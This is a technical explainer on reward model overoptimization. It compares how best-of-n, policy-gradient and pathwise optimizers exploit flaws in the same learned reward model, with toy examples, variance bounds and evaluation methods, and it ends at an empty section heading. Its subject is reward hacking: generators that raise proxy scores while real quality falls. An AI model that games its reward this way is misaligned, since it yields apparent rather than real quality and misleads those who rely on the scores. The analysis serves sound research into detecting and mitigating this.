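# How fast gradient-based and sampling-based optimizers overoptimize the same reward model

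## The three kinds of optimizer and the quantity being measured

Developers of language models, image generators and molecule-design systems often train one neural network, the reward model, to give an imperfect estimate of how good an output is. They then adjust another network, the generator, until its outputs score well. The outputs improve at first, but after enough adjustment the score keeps rising while their actual quality levels off or drops. This failure is called reward model overoptimization, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

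How soon this happens may depend on the optimizer, the procedure that pushes the score up. Some optimizers use only the scores of outputs the generator has already produced. Others differentiate the reward model, which means they compute how its score would respond to a small change in each part of an output, and pass that information back into the generator. Differentiating yields far more information per output, but it may also be a very direct way to find the reward model's mistakes.

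### Reward models and the turning point

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns from rewards that its environment supplies, such as points in a game. When developers use reinforcement learning to tune language models, a learned model of human preferences replaces the environment's reward function, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers of image generators also need a substitute, because they want pictures that are more beautiful or better composed. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, call such goals the "true reward" and note that no loss function expresses them, so developers optimize measurable proxies.

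Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two outputs $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt $c$ and picks the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ assigns each output a number, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\hat r(c,a)-\hat r(c,b))\big)}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices annotators made. If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance of an annotator choosing either is 50%. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so raw scores from different reward models can't be compared directly. Comparisons between optimizers are clearest when both optimize the same reward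 model.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million pairwise votes on images from more than 100 generators. Its developers excluded careless voters and randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images so that the scores would depend less on these properties. They still added a separate penalty during optimization for kinds of score-gaming they had observed. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows an image optimized against HPSv3, a scorer of human preference, that earns a high score while violating the prompt. The image does well on surface appeal but badly on structure and on the details the prompt asked for.

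The score that the optimizer maximizes is the proxy reward. Seeing the failure at all takes some other measure of quality that the optimizer never uses, the held-out reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal sign of trouble. Write $\hat J(t)$ for the average proxy reward after $t$ updates and $J(t)$ for the average held-out reward. The sign is a step at which

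$$\hat J(t+1) > \hat J(t) \quad\text{and}\quad J(t+1) < J(t).$$

The turning point is the moment in the run when $J$ peaks. Overoptimization is the period after that, when $\hat J$ still rises and $J$ stalls or falls. "Overoptimization" is narrower than "reward hacking", which also covers exploits present from the start of a run.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce this shape. If the reward model returned the true quality plus 5 for every output, its scores would all be wrong, but it would still rank outputs perfectly, and no amount of optimization would do harm. Wahi uses an example of this kind and lists four shapes from earlier theory: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The shape depends on whether the reward model makes errors on the outputs the optimizer moves toward, so the choice of optimizer could matter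 even when the reward model stays fixed.

### How each optimizer uses the reward model

Take one reward model $\hat r$ and one starting generator $\pi_0$, which produces an output $y$ for a prompt $c$ with probability $\pi_0(y\mid c)$.

**Best-of-n** leaves the generator alone. It draws $n$ outputs, scores each, and returns the highest scorer:

$$y^\star = \arg\max_{i=1,\dots,n} \hat r(c,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi_0(\cdot\mid c)$$

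The only setting is $n$. There is no optimization at $n=1$, and selection gets stronger as $n$ grows. Every returned output is one the starting generator could have produced anyway, which limits both how much selection can improve the outputs and how much damage it can do. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that selection in general works only if high-reward outputs already have enough probability. Outputs that exploit a flaw in the reward model must also be probable enough to be drawn. If the generator produces such an output once in a thousand draws, it appears in about 1% of batches of ten and in more than 99% of batches of 5,000.

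**Policy-gradient reinforcement learning** changes the generator's weights $\theta$. It samples a batch of outputs, scores them, and then makes the high scorers more likely and the low scorers less likely. The rule is the score-function gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E\big[\hat r(c,y)\big] = \mathbb E\big[(\hat r(c,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid c)\big]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, often the average score of the batch. Suppose four outputs score 2, 3, 3 and 8. Their average is 4, so their weights in the update are −2, −1, −1 and +4. The update raises the probability of the output that scored 8, but contains no information about which feature of that output earned the score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) lists PPO, RLOO and GRPO as the usual algorithms for language models. All three maximize the expected proxy reward this way, but they differ in how they set the baseline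 and in how far the generator can move in one step. The reward enters only as a number, so it can come from anything that returns one, including a person.

**Direct reward backpropagation** needs more from the reward model. Think of the generator as a function that turns random noise $\epsilon$ and a prompt into an output, $y=f_\theta(\epsilon,c)$. If the generator and the reward model are both differentiable, the chain rule runs from the score all the way back to the weights:

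$$\nabla_\theta\, \hat r\big(c,f_\theta(\epsilon,c)\big) = \left(\frac{\partial f_\theta(\epsilon,c)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_y\, \hat r(c,y)$$

The factor on the right, $\nabla_y \hat r$, has one number for each component of the output. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, that is 786,432 numbers, each giving the effect on the score of slightly changing one colour value in one pixel. The factor on the left converts these effects into changes in the weights. An optimizer of this kind is called a pathwise optimizer, and it can move toward images unlike any it has sampled. But the gradient comes from the reward model, so it can point in the wrong direction where the score is an inaccurate measure of quality.

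Pathwise optimization suits image generators because of how they work. A diffusion model, the most common kind, makes an image by repeated denoising. It starts from an array $y_T$ of random Gaussian values. At each step a network takes the current noisy array and estimates a slightly cleaner one, and the sampler moves there and adds a little fresh noise:

$$y_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(y_t,t,c) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon_t$$

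After $T$ steps (McAllister and colleagues use 40), the array is a finished picture, with the coarse layout settled early and the detail late. Some samplers leave out the fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Every operation in the chain is smooth, so a small change in the weights makes a small change in the pixels. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* that the random draws don't block the reward gradient, because each draw can be written as a mean plus scaled noise and the gradient can pass through the mean.

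Gradients can't pass directly from the reward model through generated text to the language model's weights. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and then picks one. A slight change in the weights almost always leaves the pick the same, until a larger change makes it jump to a different token. The derivative of the chosen token is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. One workaround, the Gumbel-softmax technique, adds a particular kind of random noise to the token probabilities and passes on a weighted blend of tokens instead of a single one. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) uses it to train models that reason in such blends, and lists as one advantage that the blends stay close to real tokens. A reward model trained on ordinary text may score an unnatural blend arbitrarily, so the technique introduces its own source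 of error.

The same diffusion model can also be trained with policy gradients. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how DDPO treats each denoising step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution, which supplies the log-probabilities that the score-function gradient needs. Image generators are therefore a useful test bed, since one generator and one reward model can serve all three optimizers. The pathwise methods differ mainly in how much of the denoising chain they differentiate. ReFL differentiates one randomly chosen step, and DRaFT differentiates the last several. Differentiating the whole chain takes a lot of memory, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*.

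They also point out a problem with rewards that come from a physics simulation or another black box with no usable gradient. Best-of-n and policy gradients can use the black box directly, but backpropagation requires someone to train a differentiable imitation of it. The pathwise optimizer therefore maximizes a learned proxy even when accurate rewards were available.

Some newer methods fit neither of the two older schemes for training the weights. *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several, including DiffusionNFT, that keep the ordinary denoising loss and put the reward into its target. Because DiffusionNFT uses only reward values, it is a sampling-based optimizer, like best-of-n and policy gradients.

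### The same route faster, or a worse route

Suppose a pathwise run reaches its turning point after 100 updates and a policy-gradient run reaches its own after 400. The pathwise optimizer may simply raise the proxy reward faster, with both runs reaching their turning points at the same proxy reward. Or it may find a worse kind of output, which loses more quality for each point of proxy reward gained.

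Separating the two requires the proxy-to-held-out curve, which plots held-out reward against proxy reward, rather than a plot against updates. In this table, whose numbers are invented, runs A and B share a curve. Run C has a different curve, although its proxy reward rises at the same pace as run A's.

| Proxy reward | Updates, run A | Updates, run B | Held-out reward, runs A and B | Held-out reward, run C |
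|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 600 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

After 200 updates, run A has fallen to 0.2, while run B is at 0.6 and still rising. An experimenter who stopped both runs there would report that only A overoptimizes. But when plotted against proxy reward, both runs follow the same curve, which peaks at 0.9 when the proxy reaches 2. Run A only needs to be stopped earlier, and it reaches the peak in a quarter of the updates that run B needs. Run C never exceeds 0.5, no matter when it is stopped, so improving it requires a different optimizer, a penalty or a better reward model.

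There are reasons to expect either result. The two gradient formulas above both estimate the slope of the same quantity, the average proxy reward, which suggests that the optimizers would follow the same curve. But Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, report a hypothesis from earlier work that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to reward gradients. The sampling-based optimizer could also be the one with the worse curve. McAllister and colleagues argue that policy-gradient updates for diffusion models consist largely of noise that doesn't increase the reward, and that this noise makes image style and other unscored properties drift. Such drift would lower the sampling-based curve because it reduces quality without increasing the proxy reward.

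Proxy reward is a flawed scale for comparing optimizers because a slow one may never reach the level at which a fast one's output quality began to fall. If the slow one shows no decline, that may only be because it did not get that far. The main alternative is KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the optimized output distribution has moved from the starting one. A cap on it is called a divergence budget. For a given budget, the highest expected proxy reward comes from exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(b\,\hat r)$ and rescales. For diffusion models, experimenters usually add up the divergence over all denoising steps. This sum, the path KL, is an upper bound on the divergence of the finished images. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) advise against using KL divergence to compare different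 optimizers, because methods differ so much in how far they move the distribution for a similar amount of optimization.

### What can stand in for quality

The held-out reward used above always depends on how it is measured, which is why Wahi calls true reward an idealization. The same run can have one turning point when measured by human ratings and a different one, or none, when measured by a second scorer.

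A **gold reward model** is the cheapest way to get detailed curves. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Because the gold model's score defines quality, quality is known at every checkpoint. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, any conclusion about deployed systems then rests on a synthetic stand-in. Gao's gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, and an error common to both would not show up as a gap between their scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reduce that risk by using a gold model of 70 billion parameters from one model family and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion from another. They also test how much label noise matters. Gao's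 labels always favoured the response with the higher gold score, a consistency no group of people would show. When Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula instead, 33.6% of 300,000 labels changed.

For images, experimenters usually check for overoptimization with a **second preference scorer**. They optimize one scorer and watch others, as Kang and colleagues do when they plot ImageReward and HPSv2 against the reward under optimization. But many of these scorers build on the same image-and-text network, CLIP, and can share its gaps. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which one image was clean and the other had visible defects, such as distorted objects or duplicated limbs. The HPS scorer rated the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, while a popular aesthetic scorer did so in 84 and ImageReward in 133. A run that starts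 producing malformed hands could therefore still score well on two scorers. A fall in the second score is better evidence of overoptimization than a rise is of real improvement. However, an aesthetic score and a prompt-matching score measure different things, so the second score can also fall because the proxy never covered what it measures.

**Human ratings** come closest to measuring true quality, but they take the most time and money. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) notes that the time needed to recruit and train participants, as well as to collect their ratings, limits how many models researchers evaluate. In practice, researchers tend to have only a few checkpoints rated, so they can locate a turning point only roughly. Raters are also inconsistent and often not experts. Using a single judge can be fast, as when one of McAllister's co-authors compared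 3,200 image pairs in about four hours, but the results reflect only that person's taste.

**Distribution statistics** compare whole collections of images. The best known, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), passes generated and reference images through a standard recognition network and measures how far apart the means and spreads of the resulting features are, so lower is better. It can detect when a generator has collapsed into a single style, which scores for individual images miss. But FID doesn't compare each image with its prompt, so a set can match the reference statistics even when its images fit their prompts badly. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) also documents cases in which stronger prompt guidance or more denoising steps improved individual images but worsened FID. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), whose experiments train generators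 directly on Fréchet distances, the model with the best FID was often not the best-looking one. Reward tuning is meant to change the distribution, so a rising FID alone doesn't show whether the change is wanted or harmful.

Where a **true simulator** exists, it removes most of this doubt. In a simulated control task, the program that defines success can score every run exactly, and the learned proxy's error is the difference between the two scores. Molecular design has similar physics-based software, such as AutoDock, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of these programs are not differentiable. This makes them hard to use with a pathwise optimizer, which needs gradients, but it also means nobody can accidentally backpropagate through the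 program used for evaluation. The computed score is exact for the simulation, but only a laboratory assay can show whether the molecule binds in a test tube.

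## What theory predicts about speed and direction

When the proxy reward is smooth and both optimizers train the same randomly sampling generator, the pathwise and score-function gradients have the same average but differ in how noisy they are. Many practical methods break these conditions, and even when the conditions hold, the difference in noise can change the path that training takes.

### Two estimates of one gradient

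Take a generator whose output is a single number, $x=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\mu$ is the only weight. The slope of the average proxy reward has two equivalent forms:

$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb E[\hat r(x)] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\!\left[\hat r(x)\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right]}_{\text{score-function}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\hat r'(x)\big]}_{\text{pathwise}}$$

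Raising $\mu$ shifts the bell curve of outputs to the right. The score-function form of the gradient expresses this shift as a change in the probability of each output, while the pathwise form expresses it as a movement of each output. Integration by parts converts one form into the other. For $\hat r=x^2$, both equal $2\mu$.

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev et al., 2026) states the result for any generator that adds noise of a fixed shape to an adjustable mean, as each noisy step of a diffusion model does. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators to work in fewer steps, notes that the equality also holds over a whole chain of such steps. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) goes further and rewrites ReFL, DRaFT, DDPO and the GRPO family as regressions toward one kind of target. At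 each denoising step, the target is the original network's output plus a correction toward higher expected final reward. Backpropagation methods estimate the correction from reward gradients, and policy-gradient methods estimate it from reward values multiplied by the noise the sampler added.

The two estimates can have very different variances. Suppose the reward rises with slope 1 along one direction of a $d$-dimensional output and ignores all the others. Every pathwise sample gives the exact gradient. A score-function sample multiplies the reward by the noise in all $d$ directions, and even with the best constant baseline, the average squared length of its error is $d+1$. For the 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 image, the error is about 887 times as long as the gradient. This ratio doesn't transfer directly to a real generator, which adjusts shared weights rather than separate pixels.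 But *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) also says that score-function variance often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables.

The ranking can reverse when the reward is rough. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound on pathwise variance that depends on the steepest slope of the reward and not on the dimension. Fine ripples give a reward model steep slopes almost everywhere, which makes the pathwise gradient noisy but adds almost no bias. For example, if $\hat r=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ and the sampling noise is $\sigma=0.01$, the ripples are narrower than the noise, so they cancel in the average and the expected gradient is 1 to within $10^{-20}$. However, a single pathwise sample has a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 1.6 for a score-function sample with a baseline.

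### Where the equality fails

The cancellation depends on the sampling noise. Without it, a pathwise run on the rippled reward starts from $x=0$ with a slope of 11, climbs the first ripple and stops at $x\approx0.0017$. This matters for image generators because pathwise methods often use deterministic samplers, in which only the starting noise is random. Policy gradients need noise at every step they train, since otherwise the step has no probability density to differentiate. When the pathwise method uses a deterministic sampler, the two methods therefore maximize different averages. Tighkhorshid and colleagues argue that pathwise ascent is more exposed to reward hacking because every sample follows the scoring network's gradient exactly, while policy gradients follow it only on average and smoothed by noise. This is a good argument against deterministic samplers but a weaker one against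 pathwise gradients in general, because noise in the sampling chain also smooths the pathwise average.

Truncated backpropagation changes the average direction too. Lee and colleagues show that DRaFT-K, which differentiates only the last $K$ denoising steps, is equivalent to using the full correction at those steps and none at the earlier ones. The reward gradient therefore never reaches the steps that settle the layout. Those steps still change, because all steps share one network, but the update doesn't measure whether their changes help. ReFL is biased for a different reason. It scores a one-shot prediction of the finished picture from a partly denoised one, which is poor when much noise remains. Lee and colleagues find that such shortcuts have low variance but severe bias at the noisiest steps. Score-function estimates are unbiased throughout, but they get noisier toward the end of the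 chain.

When a reward has jumps, the pathwise estimate can be wrong with nothing in the samples to show it. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) uses a reward that is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Its derivative is zero wherever a sample lands, so the pathwise estimate is always zero, with zero variance. For an output centred on the threshold with $\sigma=1$, the true slope of the expected reward is 0.40, and the score-function estimate is correct on average. A steep ramp causes nearly the same problem. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, about one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp, and 96% of batches of 100 samples miss it. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". In their simulated physical systems, the two estimators differed in which optimum they reached as well as in speed.

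Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced the effect in controlled cases. In practical robotics tasks, they found that controlling variance mattered more and that a method with no test for jumps did well. Learned reward models are usually continuous networks, so exact jumps should be rarer in them than in physical contact. But rewards such as compressed file size are constant between jumps, so they give a pathwise optimizer no gradient.

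Clipping changes the updates that policy-gradient methods make. PPO and GRPO reuse each batch for several updates and track the ratio of each output's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Once that ratio has moved by more than a set fraction (often 20% in language models) in the direction the reward favours, the output stops contributing to the gradient. The first update on a batch is unaffected, but later updates leave out some samples and no longer estimate the plain policy gradient.

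These departures can all occur in the same experiment. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained image generators by policy gradient and by backpropagation with the same reward, starting weights and budget. When the reward came from CLIP, policy gradient reached a better FID on small ImageNet images (18.84 against 21.72). However, the backpropagation runs also used a deterministic chain and a truncated backward pass, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of gradient access.

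In language models, the pathwise gradient in this equality can't be computed, because sampling discrete tokens breaks the path from the reward model to the weights. Asadulaev and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO training still approximates a pathwise signal, since gradients flow between positions through the model's attention layers. They bound the missing part by a quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of each token. But those gradients pass only through the language model. GRPO receives the reward model's score as a single number, with no information about how changing the text would change the score.

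### A generator with one narrow direction

Equal average gradients don't guarantee a good direction. A two-dimensional example shows how both methods can go wrong together. The starting generator produces $x_1$ with standard deviation 1 and, independently, $x_2$ with standard deviation 0.01, both centred on zero. The rewards are

$$\hat r = x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{(proxy)}, \qquad r = x_1 - x_2^2 \quad\text{(held-out)}.$$

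The proxy is nearly perfect on the starting outputs, where $x_2$ hardly varies. Its flaw is that it pays for increases in $x_2$, which lower quality once they are large. Training adjusts only the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, so the proxy gain is $\mu_1+\mu_2$ and the held-out gain is $\mu_1-\mu_2^2$. The KL divergence from the start is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_1^2}{1^2}+\frac{\mu_2^2}{0.01^2}\right).$$

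Plain gradient ascent adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to the means. The proxy has slope 1 in both directions, so both means move equally. When each has reached $m$, the proxy gain is $2m$ and the held-out gain is $m-m^2$. The held-out gain peaks at 0.25 when $m=0.5$ and the proxy gain is 1, then falls back to zero when the proxy gain reaches 2. At the peak, $\mu_2$ has moved 50 of its own standard deviations, so it contributes $50^2/2$, or 1,250 nats, to the KL divergence, while $\mu_1$ contributes 0.125.

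Exponential tilting, which multiplies the starting density by $\exp(b\,\hat r)$, instead shifts each mean by $b$ times that coordinate's variance, to $\mu_1=b$ and $\mu_2=0.0001\,b$. At a proxy gain of 1, $b\approx1$, the held-out gain is 0.9999 and the divergence is 0.50 nats. Tilting also has a turning point, but at a proxy gain of about 50 million.

Best-of-4 comes close to this without using a gradient. The highest of four standard Gaussian draws averages 1.03, and nearly all the variation in the proxy comes from $x_1$, so the proxy gain and the held-out gain are both about 1.03. For continuous outputs, the divergence of best-of-$n$ is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for $n=4$. Tilting reaches the same proxy gain with a divergence of 0.53 nats.

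| Method | Proxy gain | Held-out gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent, pathwise gradient | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1,250 |
| Plain ascent, score-function gradient, 50,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1,500 |
| Exponential tilting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.64 |

The score-function row gives averages over many runs. It is worse than the pathwise row because of noise.

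### How noise lowers the curve

Write $x_1=z_1$ and $x_2=0.01\,z_2$, with $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard Gaussian. At the start of training, one sample's score-function estimate of the slope in the $x_2$ direction is

$$(x_1+x_2)\,\frac{x_2}{0.01^2} \;=\; 100\,z_1z_2+z_2^2 .$$

The estimate for $x_2$ has a mean of 1, which is the correct slope, and a variance of 10,002, which gives a standard deviation of about 100. Almost all of this variance comes from $x_1$, which changes the reward for reasons unrelated to $x_2$. Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so it takes about 10,000 samples to reduce the noise to the size of the slope. The estimate for $x_1$ needs only two samples, because its standard deviation is 1.4 times its slope. Suh and colleagues prove a bound on score-function variance that also grows with the number of noisy dimensions and steps, and with $1/\sigma^2$.

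A sampling-based optimizer moves $\mu_2$ even when its batches are too small to show that raising $x_2$ increases the reward. With a batch of 100, the estimated slope for $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 10, so a typical update moves $\mu_2$ about ten times as far as $\mu_1$, in a nearly random direction. Over many updates, these moves form a random walk on top of the steady climb.

The walk leaves the average proxy gain unchanged, because upward and downward moves cancel in a linear reward. It still lowers quality through the $-x_2^2$ term, which falls when $x_2$ moves in either direction. When the proxy gain reaches 1, the expected quality loss from noise is about 2,500 divided by the total number of samples, however the run splits them into batches. With 50,000 samples the loss is 0.05, which lowers the held-out gain from 0.25 to 0.20. With 10,000 samples the loss is 0.25, which cancels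 the entire gain.

In this example, both methods do badly, but the sampling-based gradient method does worse because it has lower held-out reward at the same proxy reward. The loss from its random walk depends on the held-out reward being curved in the noisy direction, $x_2$. If the held-out reward were linear in $x_2$, the random walk would not lower it on average. McAllister and colleagues' explanation of style drift in image generators has the same structure.

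### Measuring steps by divergence

Plain ascent treats a shift of 0.1 in $\mu_1$ and a shift of 0.1 in $\mu_2$ as equally large, although the second takes the generator ten standard deviations from its usual outputs. A trust-region method instead limits the KL divergence of each step. The step that gains the most proxy reward within that limit is proportional to the gradient multiplied by the covariance of the outputs, here $(1,\,0.0001)$. This is the natural gradient for the means of a Gaussian. It follows the exponential-tilting path exactly, so at a proxy gain of 1 it has a held-out gain of 1.00 and a KL divergence of 0.50 nats. At a step size of 0.01, it needs 100 updates to reach that proxy gain, while plain ascent needs 50.

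The rescaling also protects the score-function method. It multiplies the whole estimate for $x_2$, including the noise, by 0.0001. The signal-to-noise ratio stays as bad as before, but the noise has hardly any effect. After 10,000 samples, the random walk has moved $\mu_2$ by about 0.0001, which lowers held-out reward by about one part in 100 million. Both gradient methods then follow practically the same curve as tilting.

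A KL penalty, the more common safeguard, subtracts $\alpha$ times the divergence from the average proxy reward. Uehara and colleagues show that the best generator under this objective is the exponentially tilted one, with $b=1/\alpha$, and they formulate both PPO and reward backpropagation with this penalty. If both optimizers converge, they reach the same distribution, but the penalty does not determine the path they take. At the start the divergence and its slope are both zero, so the first plain step still moves both means equally. In the example with $\alpha=1$, plain ascent overshoots in $x_2$ and diverges unless the step size is below 0.0002. With steps that small, $\mu_1$ takes at least 15,000 updates to cover 95% of the distance to its optimum.

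### From two dimensions to a neural generator

The example's most important assumption is where the flaw lies. If the held-out reward were $x_2-x_1^2$, the flaw would lie in the direction the starting generator explores most. Tilting to a proxy gain of 1 would then lower the held-out reward by about 1, while plain ascent would still raise it by 0.25. Staying close to the starting distribution helps only when the reward model is more accurate there. That is plausible for a reward model trained on typical outputs, but a bias such as a preference for saturated colours can affect typical outputs too. Best-of-n would exploit such a flaw just as both gradient methods do.

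A neural generator also has no small covariance matrix to multiply by, so the natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call this impractical for large language models, and developers use approximations instead. TRPO, a trust-region method, caps the KL divergence of each update. Its successor, PPO, replaces the cap with clipping. Clipping doesn't turn the step toward the tilting direction and, as Tighkhorshid and colleagues point out, it limits each update but not the total distance. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes severe reward hacking in FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO, two policy-gradient methods for image generators, to clipping that did not work. With corrected clipping, gold scores were higher at comparable proxy scores.

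In Lee and colleagues' comparison, PPO and GRPO include a term that ties each update to the previous version of the generator, and DRaFT and ReFL do not. An experiment that runs each method as published therefore varies both access to the reward gradient and control of the step. If DRaFT or ReFL overoptimizes sooner, the lack of that term may be the reason.

Diffusion models have something like the narrow direction $x_2$ in their late steps, where little noise is added. With matched noise levels, the divergence at one denoising step is $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$, where $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_0$ are the tuned and original means and $\sigma_t$ is the noise added at that step. A shift of length 0.01 adds 0.5 nats to the divergence where $\sigma_t=0.01$, but only 0.00005 nats where $\sigma_t=1$. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that score-function estimates are noisiest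 in the late steps, which are also where DRaFT-K applies all of its guidance. The analogy is loose, because the noise within a step is usually equal in every direction, so the penalty at that step is the same for a natural change to the picture as for an unnatural one of the same size.

Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to apply gradients, complicates the prediction further. It divides each weight's average gradient by the recent typical size of that gradient, including noise. In the example with batches of 100, the score-function estimate for $x_2$ has a typical size of 10, so Adam shrinks its steady climb to about a tenth of the climb in $x_1$. With a step size of 0.001, the held-out gain at a proxy gain of 1 rises to roughly 0.90. The pathwise gradient has no noise here, so Adam still moves both means equally and the held-out gain stays at 0.25, which reverses the ranking of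 the two gradient methods. It is unclear whether this happens in a real network, because Adam rescales individual weights and each weight affects many features of the output. The example still shows that noise can make the sampling-based method better or worse, depending on the update rule.

### Reward variance and speed

Policy gradients can also be slow for a reason that has nothing to do with sampling noise. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the exact gradient for a prompt is small whenever the model's likely responses to it all score about the same:

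$$\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\hat r]\big\rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(\hat r)^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights, and $\mathrm{SD}(\hat r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across responses to that prompt. Cutting this standard deviation by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 100, even if the average score is far from the best possible. PPO has the same problem, and Adam doesn't remove it. Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing.

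In the 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues prove that the time a run needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models on a common scale, using a separate, high-quality reward model for the held-out reward. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward and 0.83 with the rise in held-out reward, but these figures come from only a handful of reward models. One of them, built to have low variance, ranked every pair of responses correctly but raised the held-out reward more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first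 couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the held-out reward more than training on the held-out reward directly. But when policy gradient runs long enough on a proxy, the held-out reward levels off sooner and may fall. Low variance can therefore delay the point where the held-out reward starts to fall without making the reward model any safer.

Low reward variance can also slow a pathwise optimizer. The 2023 bound doesn't apply directly to an image generator because it relies on the softmax function that language models use to produce token probabilities, but a simpler bound does. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* writes the expected gradient as a covariance between the reward and the slope of the log-probability. For a Gaussian output with noise $\sigma$, this limits the gradient with respect to the mean to $\mathrm{SD}(\hat r)/\sigma$. The pathwise gradient has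 the same expectation, so the same limit applies. Both methods therefore slow down if the reward model is nearly flat over the whole range that the noise covers.

The limit is loose when the noise is narrow. If the proxy in the example were $x_2$ alone, its standard deviation would be only 0.01, but the slope would still be 1 and both methods would climb at full speed. So low reward variance does not put policy gradients at a particular disadvantage when both methods train the same noisy generator. The methods do differ when a deterministic sampler has collapsed to one image per prompt. Its outputs for a prompt all score the same, so comparing them gives no signal, but the reward model may still have a slope at that image that a pathwise optimizer can follow.

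GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which again changes the relation between variance and speed. Four images that score 0.281, 0.282, 0.282 and 0.283 get the same weights as four that score 2, 3, 3 and 4. This removes much of the slowdown, but it also gives meaningless differences as much influence as real ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that common image scorers such as CLIP and HPSv2.1 give very similar scores to images made from one prompt, and argues that the division then directs most of the training toward spurious details. The amplification stops only when the scores are identical and every weight is zero. *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment* (2025) describes how training stagnates as reward diversity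 declines. Basic reward backpropagation does not include this division, so the size of its updates depends directly on how steep the reward model is at the current outputs.

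## How to compare divergence budgets across optimizers

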